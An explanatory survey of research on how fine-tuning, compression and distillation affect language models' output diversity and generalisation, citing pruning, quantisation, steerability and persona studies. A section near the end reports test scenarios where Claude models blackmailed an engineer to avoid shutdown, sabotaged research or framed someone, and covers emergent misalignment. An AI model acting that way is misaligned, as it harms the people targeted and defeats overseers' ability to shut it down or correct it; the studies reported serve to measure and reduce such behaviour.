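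A small gap between the two periods, which Li and colleagues treat as a sign of robustness, can mislead. LLaMA 65B compressed the 2023 Wikipedia articles far better than LLaMA 7B, even though its compressed files grew by 31% between the periods and LLaMA 7B's by only about 4%. The larger model's gap probably reflects how much of the older text it had memorised. The Wikipedia test also understates the effect of new text, because it follows the same 500 articles from month to month and much of the text in each 2023 version is old.

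For seven models, the ranking by compression of 2023 code was the same as the ranking on the programming test HumanEval, except that two adjacent models swapped places. The ranking by compression of scientific papers matched the MMLU ranking less closely, with one model seventh on the papers and fourth on MMLU.

A compression test uses no prompt, so prompt wording cannot inflate a model's score, but the test also cannot detect prompt brittleness. The score also leaves out the size of the model itself. A model with 65 billion parameters takes up about 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while the whole Wikipedia sample was 1.9 GB.

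### Fine-tuning as joint compression

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) use data compression to explain why later training can easily undo fine-tuning. Their central claim is that a little further training damages what a model learned from a small fine-tuning set much more than what it learned from the far larger pretraining set. They call this "elasticity" and argue for it in four steps.

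1. Lowering the cross-entropy on a dataset is equivalent to compressing it, so training a model on several datasets amounts to compressing them together.
2. Each dataset forms a tree in which every token is a branch, weighted by how often the texts follow it. A model of limited size can capture the tree only down to a certain depth, and larger models reach deeper.
3. In the combined tree, the weight of a branch is the average of its weights in the separate trees, in proportion to the size of each dataset. The largest dataset therefore dominates.
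4. When a small third dataset joins the other two, the compression of both changes, but the change is larger for the smaller dataset. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data's compression changes about 1,000 times as much.

The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring.

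A simplified case with one question and two possible answers illustrates the last step. Suppose 10,000 pretraining examples are split evenly between answers A and B, and 90 of 100 fine-tuning examples have answer A. The combined probability of A is 50.4%. Adding 10 new examples, nine of them with answer B, lengthens the average code for a fine-tuning answer by about 0.0009 bits and shortens the average code for a pretraining answer by about 0.000009 bits. The first change is about 100 times the second because the combined probabilities already minimise the total code length of the first two datasets. A small shift in those probabilities hardly changes that total, so the increase across the 100 fine-tuning examples must roughly equal the decrease across the 10,000 pretraining examples.

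The result depends on how the datasets overlap. If all 10 new examples give an answer C that neither older dataset contains, the codes for both older datasets lengthen by 0.0014 bits. Ji and colleagues assume that the datasets have distinct and independent distributions, each with a few very common outputs and many rare ones. In their theorem, the measure of compression rises for both datasets, which they interpret as damage. But they define the measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so it rises when compression improves.

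A more important assumption is that the model learns all the data at once. In practice, the new examples come last, and developers can train on them many times or at a high learning rate, so their influence depends on more than their number.

The experiments support the general pattern. In models of several types and sizes, performance fell quickly at the start of further training, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretraining distribution. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The initial fall could also have a simpler cause. If fine-tuning moves a model's weights only a short way, a little training in the opposite direction will bring them back.

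If the claim is right, narrow answers learned in fine-tuning should also be fairly easy to undo. Olmo 3 is weak evidence for this, because a second round of SFT restored some of the diversity the first had removed. However, that round used about 2.2 million examples, which is a lot of further training.

### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

Developers make models smaller mainly to save memory and computing time. There are three common methods.

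*Pruning* removes weights. It can set individual weights to zero, or cut out whole parts such as layers or attention heads.

*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits. In one simple 4-bit scheme, each weight becomes a whole number from −7 to 7 multiplied by a shared scale. Which weights share a scale can matter a great deal. Suppose one row of weights is 7, −3 and 2, and another is 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. If both rows share a scale of 1, the second row becomes 0, 0 and 0. With its own scale of about 0.04, it becomes 0.30, −0.21 and 0.09.

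*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student usually learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token by minimising the forward KL divergence from teacher to student. Developers often prune a model and then distil the original into the pruned version.

### Damage that averages hide

Overall accuracy can stay almost the same while a compressed model gets much worse on rare inputs. Hooker and colleagues reported this for image classifiers in 2019, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* For example, if 10 of 1,000 test pictures are of a rare kind and a model's accuracy on those 10 falls from 80% to 20%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points.

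In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta and colleagues found that compressing language models changed many of their individual answers even when accuracy stayed nearly the same. Rewording questions can also change a model's answers without changing its overall score.

#### Which abilities survive

An average over one kind of test can hide damage to other abilities. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the percentage of its original score that Llama retained. Wanda and SparseGPT removed half the weights, while AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit quantisation methods. The two Minitron models were pruned to about half the original size and then trained by distillation.

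| Method | Knowledge | Languages and social bias | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 84 | 68 | 40 | 73 |
| SparseGPT | 86 | 74 | 48 | 88 |
| AWQ | 100 | 96 | 87 | 100 |
| GPTQ | 100 | 90 | 81 | 89 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 92 | 66 | 47 | 49 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 95 | 65 | 61 | 45 |

Most methods preserved knowledge best. The exceptions were SparseGPT, which preserved instruction-following slightly better, and AWQ, which preserved both almost completely. Quantisation did the least damage overall. Qwen usually lost less than Llama, but its reasoning also suffered under distillation, which preserved 57% of it.

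The format of the tests accounts for part of the difference. MMLU, one of the knowledge tests, has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Wanda cut Llama's MMLU score from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is 66% of the original score but only 43% of the original margin over guessing. On GSM8K's maths problems, where guessing doesn't help, the pruned model kept 25% of its score. But format cannot explain the results for the Minitron model with fewer layers, which kept nearly all of its margin on MMLU but only 39% of its GSM8K score.

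The losses also depend on the calibration data, the small sample of text that a pruning or quantisation method uses to identify which weights matter. Llama pruned by SparseGPT solved 36.9% of GSM8K problems when the calibration data was ordinary web text, and 55% when it was maths and science questions. Those questions included material from GSM8K, so the gain may be partly specific to that test. Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Matters*, point out that random calibration samples tend to miss rare words. Choosing texts to cover as many different words as possible raised the average score of compressed Llama models by less than one point.

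*UNICOMP* also scores robustness to altered wording and unfamiliar kinds of input. Across methods and models, this score fell roughly in line with performance, so there is little sign that compression made the models more brittle beyond a general loss of ability.

#### Losses in no fixed order

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, looked for rules to predict how much compression harms a model's abilities. They measured the change in cross-entropy on fixed reference answers, which is how many more bits it takes to encode a correct answer using the model's predictions. They tested twelve models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on maths, programming and questions that require combining several facts. Neither pruning 30% of the weights nor 4-bit quantisation harmed the three abilities in a consistent order, and the size of the change varied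 about a hundredfold between models.

In a controlled set of small models, losses in maths and programming grew along similar curves as pruning became heavier. Question answering followed no common curve, and its cross-entropy fell at some levels of pruning and rose at others.

This is consistent with the *UNICOMP* results. Cross-entropy on a reference answer measures how well a model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens, whereas a model that solves a problem by itself has to build on its own earlier steps. A small loss per token can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on long answers. For example, if compression lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, the chance of getting all 100 steps right in a 100-step answer falls from 37% to 13%.

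Cheng and colleagues also found that distillation can fail to generalise when it reuses the same data. They trained three small students on a teacher's answers, each with a budget of about 200,000 tokens. When the students trained on the same data about twelve times, cross-entropy on question answering rose by 0.29, 2.55 and 4.85 nats per token, and rose most in the largest student. With nine times as much distinct data and the same budget, cross-entropy fell by about 1 nat per token, but only on new questions from the dataset used for evaluation. On two other question-answering datasets, more distinct data reduced the harm but produced no improvement.

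### Correct parts and wrong wholes

Small puzzle-solving models provide an extreme case of partly correct answers. In *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?*, Jim, Kolawole and colleagues (2026) compressed models with 5 to 7 million parameters that refine an answer by running the same layers many times. Their follow-up, *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (Kolawole, Jim and colleagues, 2026), gives the results for pruning and distillation together. Each table entry gives the percentage of correct cells, then the percentage of puzzles with every cell correct.

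| Puzzle | Original | 25% pruned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 99.5 / 86.8 | 86.4 / 0 | 87.3 / 0 |
| Sudoku | 87.5 / 69.1 | 50.0 / 0 | 54.8 / 0 |
| ARC (abstract patterns) | 87.6 / 36.0 | 0.3 / 0 | not tested |

The pruned and distilled models solved none of the puzzles. Cell accuracy stayed high only on the mazes, where it may mean little because most cells are not on the route. A model could get those cells right by copying the maze without finding the route.

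If errors fell at random, a model with 99.5% cell accuracy would get all of a maze's 900 or so cells right only about 1% of the time. The original model solved 86.8% of the mazes because its errors were concentrated in a few of them. Jim and colleagues attribute the compressed models' failure to training losses that score each cell separately, and so reward plausible cells even when the puzzle as a whole is wrong. But the original models also learned from a cell-by-cell loss, so this can be only part of the explanation. The compressed models' small size probably matters too.

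Quantisation did far less damage when the developers chose the scales well. On Sudoku, one model solved 74.6% of puzzles before compression. After 4-bit quantisation, it solved 6.4% with one scale per weight matrix and 74.5% with a separate scale for each output channel. The weights in its most affected layers varied widely in size between channels, as in the two-row example above. A variant with attention in place of those layers still solved 68.3% with one scale per matrix.

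Jim and colleagues assumed that rounding errors build up each time a model repeats its layers. The follow-up tested 33 models and found that errors build up only in those whose internal state never settles. In the others, quantisation shifts the settled state by a fixed amount. Running up to 16 final repetitions with 8-bit weights brought the typical failed model from 5% of its original accuracy to 95%. The failed models had therefore kept the ability to solve the puzzles, despite their low scores.

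### Why a small student blends or drops modes

A student model may be too small to represent how the parts of its teacher's answers depend on one another. Suppose a teacher, asked for a city and its country, answers "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half. Such a student can learn how often each word occurs but not which country goes with which city.

| | Student that blends | Student that drops a mode |
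|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 25% | 100% |
| Rome, Italy | 25% | 0% |
| Paris, Italy | 25% | 0% |
| Rome, France | 25% | 0% |
| Forward KL | 1 bit | infinite |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 1 bit |

The first student covers both modes but gets half of its answers wrong, while the second is always right but has collapsed onto one mode. Distillation normally minimises forward KL, which favours blending the modes, whereas reverse KL favours dropping one. A student large enough to link the two words could avoid both problems, but it would also copy any collapse in its teacher.

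### Repetition loops in pruned language models

In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that pruned language models are more likely to fall into repetition loops. They gave Llama models the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and had them generate 200 more. The table gives the percentage of texts in which one repeated phrase took up a large part of the output.

| Model | Top-p sampling at 0.9 | Greedy decoding |
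|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9 | 26.6 |
| Pruned, narrower layers | 12.4 | 63.1 |
| Pruned, fewer layers | 15.4 | 63.7 |

The pruned models had also been fine-tuned on a set of instructions to restore their abilities, so pruning may not be the only cause of the increase.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. At each step inside a loop, let a be the probability of the tokens that continue it and e the probability of the tokens that escape it, counting only tokens that top-p sampling keeps. The chance of staying is

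a / (a + e)

Small changes in the chance that a loop continues at each step compound quickly. If the chance is 90%, the loop lasts ten steps 35% of the time, and if it is 99%, the loop lasts ten steps 90% of the time.

They argue that compression increases both risks. A student that blends its teacher's modes gives some probability to tokens the teacher would avoid, and these can start a loop. Compression can also turn several nearly equal options into one dominant option, which makes a loop harder to leave. For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps all three. If pruning changes these to 95%, 3% and 2%, only the first remains, and if that token continues the loop, the model cannot leave the loop at that step.

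An experiment on the original model supports the idea that a few tokens determine whether a text becomes repetitive. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of each loop with other likely tokens and regenerated the rest, the share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. With sampling, regenerating without replacing the tokens would probably have avoided some of the loops. The evidence that pruning removes alternatives is less direct. In texts with artificially repeated sentences, distilled models quickly became almost certain to continue the repetition, but the experiment compared training methods and did not include the unpruned model.

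Better training can prevent most of the loops. FOCUS puts more weight in the distillation loss on tokens where the teacher is confident. RePAIR trains the model to prefer a non-repetitive continuation over a repetitive one, both starting from the point where a loop began. For a pruned Llama 3.1 8B, the share of repetitive texts was 7.3% after ordinary distillation, 1.7% with FOCUS and 0.6% with both methods. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.1. A distillation loss that combines forward and reverse KL only reduced the share to 6.7%.

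With both methods, a pruned Llama 2 13B repeated 2.2% of its three-token sequences, compared with 2.6% in real Wikipedia text. By this measure, the model's output was slightly over-dispersed, meaning more varied than the real text.

### Diversity across answers after compression

None of these model-compression studies sampled many answers to the same prompt and measured how much the answers differed. Von Rad and colleagues used greedy decoding for their reasoning tests, which gives only one answer per prompt. Cheng and colleagues scored fixed reference answers. Lee and colleagues measured repetition and variety of wording within texts.

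The result of such a measurement is hard to predict. A pruned model that turns near-ties into one dominant option should give more uniform answers, but one that gives more probability to unlikely tokens should give more varied answers, many of them wrong. Both effects could occur in the same model and partly cancel out in an average.

A direct test would be to use the original model as the target distribution and calculate the collision ratio between each compressed version and the original, first for all answers and then for only the acceptable ones. These ratios would show whether compression had narrowed or widened the spread of answers.

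## Whether lost diversity and brittle generalisation go together

Fine-tuning is a suspected cause of both faults, so one might treat them as a single failure. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Training concentrates a model's probability on a few behaviours.
2. The model can then no longer produce the other behaviours, even when a prompt calls for them.
3. Unfamiliar situations call for some of the behaviours it has lost.

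If all three hold, a model that loses diversity should also do worse on unfamiliar inputs, and restoring the diversity should help.

The evidence for concentration is good, since the final Olmo 3 models had lost about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. It is less clear that the lost behaviours become unavailable, because a model that keeps telling the same joke can usually tell others when asked for a list. Anecdotes describe more persistent cases, such as the models in *Generative AI mode collapse* that will not write poetry without rhymes. The premise about unfamiliar situations is the most doubtful, because a new situation may need the same behaviour as the old one. For example, a model with only one style of summary may still summarise any text well.

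### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

The main counterexample comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared three ways of getting answers from versions of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta:

- SFT on example answers.
- RLHF, starting from the SFT model.
- Best-of-16, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

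The summarisation models learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. News articles were the unfamiliar test. The two unfamiliar tests for instruction following were AlpacaEval, a mixture of requests from public datasets, and a set of "sequential instructions", which each ask for several steps. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

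RLHF outperformed SFT on every test, with both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar inputs was about the same for both methods on news summaries and on AlpacaEval. It was clearly smaller for RLHF only on sequential instructions.

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity by drawing 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same text were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though not on the measure of logical diversity. Its summaries of different texts were also slightly more alike.

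The loss of diversity appeared only in summarisation. Initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Yet instruction following is the task where RLHF clearly improved generalisation. Still, RLHF made summaries much less varied without making the model more sensitive to the change from Reddit to news. If lost diversity and brittle generalisation were the same failure, the RLHF model's performance should have dropped more with that change.

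Best-of-16 did even better than RLHF on both Reddit and news summaries, yet its summaries of different texts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's. Strong performance on unfamiliar text therefore did not require summaries of different texts to be more alike. A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and their variety for a given text, although one might expect it to preserve variety.

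### Changing the domain

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more training methods. In its pseudo-labelling condition, a larger "teacher" model summarises each news article, and training treats that summary as better than the human one. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is the percentage of summaries that a GPT-5 nano judge preferred to the human reference, and a lower embedding distance means less varied summaries of the same text.

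| Training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 0.46 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6 | 57.3 | 0.31 |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 0.24 |
| SFT and DPO on the teacher's news summaries | 95.8 | 78.5 | 0.07–0.08 |
| SFT and GRPO on the teacher's news summaries | 87.2 | 80.2 | 0.25 |

The model with the most varied summaries did worst on news. The two that learned from the teacher did best, but they had trained on news, so their scores there do not measure performance in an unfamiliar domain. Their unfamiliar domain was Reddit, where the DPO version won 95.8% of comparisons with almost no variety left in its summaries. That result is strong evidence against a necessary link between lost diversity and brittle generalisation, although Reddit summaries are easier to beat, since Llama won 45% of comparisons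 on Reddit and 16% on news before any fine-tuning.

The two models trained only on Reddit more strongly support a link. Adding DPO roughly halved the embedding distance and widened the gap between Reddit and news from 23.5 to 31.8 points. The higher Reddit win rate after DPO does not explain the wider gap. If DPO had changed the logits of both win rates by the same amount, the news win rate would have been about 77% instead of 58%.

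Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, are highly brittle. But the gap between Reddit and news win rates exaggerates the problem. GRPO trained on Reddit data had a gap of only 3.8 points. Its news win rate, however, was 58.8%, almost the same as DPO's. DPO's gap was larger because it did much better on Reddit. DPO made the model more specialised, but no worse at summarising news than the alternatives did.

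The loss of diversity with the teacher's data was mostly avoidable. GRPO kept about three times as much embedding distance as DPO and did slightly better on news. Some of the sameness came directly from the teacher. About 10% of the student's summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and 0.2% of human ones. The judge could not detect this repetition because it was given one summary at a time.

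A judge can also miss brittleness. In a second test, models trained on answers to engineering questions then answered cooking questions. Their scores barely fell, even though they often treated cooking as an engineering problem. When the judge's instructions penalised answers in the wrong style, the win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. In this test a narrow habit did carry over to questions it did not fit, but Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity only for summaries, not for these answers.

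### Default collapse and steerability loss

The best evidence for a link comes from Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They distinguish two effects of training a model towards one point of view:

- *Default collapse:* the model nearly always expresses one perspective when the prompt does not specify any.
- *Steerability loss:* the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective when the prompt explicitly asks for it.

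For example, an assistant may suggest recipes with meat by default. If it switches to vegan recipes once it is told that the user is vegan, it has a narrow default but is still steerable.

#### The experiment

Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, giving twelve training runs per model. They held back all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4, but used DPO and RLHF on only one of these models each.

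During SFT, the models came to choose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell more gradually. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the requested action both when instructed to take one side and when instructed to take the other. A model that always chooses the individualist action therefore scores zero, even though its choices match half of the instructions.

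Llama 3.1's steerability was close to zero by the end of SFT. The models had started out highly steerable towards either side, so the instructions were not too hard for them. They also lost steerability on topics left out of training. DPO and RLHF also reduced steerability, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss worse.

If the task is to answer according to a stated principle, steerability loss meets the working definition of brittle generalisation. The trained models do well when the prompt states the principle they learned and fail when an equally easy prompt states the opposite principle. In this experiment, ordinary instructions could no longer elicit other behaviours, which the new prompts required.

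#### Whether the ability is gone

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it cannot identify the action that fits, or because it can but chooses the other action. Dierking and colleagues separated these cases with a recognition test, in which they described one of the two values and asked the model which action expresses it. Recognition fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and it also failed on most of the questions where steering failed.

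They then trained the final Llama 3.1 models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. After a small number of updates, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on held-out questions, but the models largely kept their one-sided default.

Such a quick recovery suggests that the training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it. The recognition test may also overstate how much of the ability the models had lost, because a model with a strong tendency to choose the individualist action will fail the test even if it understands both actions. In support of this reading, some models that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, although that ability also declined with further training. Recognition prompts and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may also have directly improved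 performance on the other.

#### A common cause or a chain of causes

These results show that the same training can produce both faults, but not that lost diversity caused the loss of steerability. A model can be steerable without a varied default. Early in training, a model could have a one-sided default and still follow instructions to take the other side, and after recognition training, steerability returned while the default stayed narrow.

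A simpler explanation is that the right answer in training always came from the same side, so the model could ignore any perspective stated in the instruction and still answer correctly. The models that learned to choose option A in maths tests failed for a similar reason.

A more direct test would keep the default varied during training and check whether steerability survives. Dierking and colleagues have developed a method that could be used for this. It adds a second penalty to the usual RLHF objective:

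maximise: average reward − β × KL(model‖starting model) − λ × KL(perspectives expressed‖target)

The target says how often each perspective should appear. At the optimum, answers within a perspective keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them, and only the shares of the perspectives change. If p is a perspective's share under ordinary RLHF and q is its target share, its new share is proportional to

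p^(β/(β+λ)) × q^(λ/(β+λ))

Suppose a model trained with ordinary RLHF would express one of two views 99% of the time, while the target is an even split. Setting λ equal to β reduces that to 91%, and setting λ to nine times β reduces it to 61%.

In two preliminary trials, the method concentrated answers on the rewarded side of one pair of values and brought the mix of views on another pair closer to its target. It is still unknown whether the method also preserves steerability.

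### How far trained behaviour carries

Safety training is a different kind of test, because developers want some behaviours to be the same everywhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often, on average, it took the unethical option in scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

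| Training data | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so these conversations look very different from the test. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and it gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on cases like the test lowered the test scores but did not improve held-out audits.

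The reasons in the answers had a large effect on the rate of unethical actions. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, then on ordinary chat data. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

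Such successes may be less common than the failures. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement, not a controlled comparison, but it comes from inside the company that trains Claude.

These findings concern brittle generalisation, and neither source connects it to a loss of output diversity. Kutasov and colleagues did find that models improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests when chat-based training data was made more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complex instructions, even though the tools were of no use for the task. But varied training inputs are different from varied outputs. This training aims to produce a model that doesn't blackmail anyone in any situation, so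 better generalisation here means less variety in what the model does.

### Persona-model collapse

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security flaws, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that this training also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. If so, lost diversity would be part of this failure of generalisation.

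The experiment used four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, each in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and a control fine-tuned on secure code. The models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme ratings. For GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% for the control. The differences between characters' average ratings grew by an average of 70% across the four models. The measured consistency of repeated answers by the same character fell by 75%. It also fell by 60% in the controls, so most of the inconsistency came from fine-tuning in general and not from the harmful content.

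"Collapse" describes only part of this pattern. With the original model as the target, the ratings are too concentrated at the ends of the scale, but each character's repeated answers to the same question vary too much, which is over-dispersion. A character who used to answer 4 every time might now answer 5 most of the time and 0 the rest.

Some evidence points to narrowing inside the models. Costa and Vicente gave the three versions of Qwen3 235B descriptions of 1,000 characters and recorded the internal state that each description produced. They calculated the effective number of directions in which these states varied, using the same kind of formula as the inverse collision probability. After training on insecure code, this number was 10.5% lower in the last layer than in the original model, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than in the control. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference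 from the control was only about half a percentage point. Each condition had one training run, so the difference could partly reflect chance in training.

The main rival explanation is that the model can still represent many characters but now prefers a darker one as its default. Costa and Vicente give two arguments that this is not the full explanation. First, the original models gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness when they played toxic characters, whereas the models trained on insecure code still rated these statements highly. Second, if every character had shifted towards a darker one by the same amount, the effective number of directions would have stayed the same. But a preference for darker characters could change the internal states less uniformly, and both processes could occur together.

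A general loss of ability is a less likely explanation. None of the four models showed a detectable drop on MMLU after training on insecure code, and GPT-4o still made no errors on a simple task with the same answer format. But the experiment cannot establish that damage to the characters causes the bad behaviour. Costa and Vicente suggest training on harmful data while keeping the characters' original answers fixed. If the model still became misaligned, this would show that misalignment can occur without damage to the characters.

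### The four combinations

Models can have either fault without the other. Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on Reddit had the most varied summaries of the versions in the table, but its win rate fell by 23.5 points on news. Olmo 3 7B's win rate fell by only 4 points with the same training and change of domain, so harder articles are unlikely to explain all of Llama's drop. The examples in the bottom row below are the same Llama 3.1 models before and after recognition training. The example of a varied and robust model is constructed.

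| | Robust | Brittle |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied** | A model names different trees about as often as people do, with or without typos in the request. | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on Reddit writes varied summaries but does much worse on news. |
| **Collapsed** | After recognition training, Llama 3.1 still favours one side by default but follows instructions for either side on over 90% of new questions. | Before recognition training, Llama 3.1 favours one side by default and chooses it even when the prompt asks for the other. |
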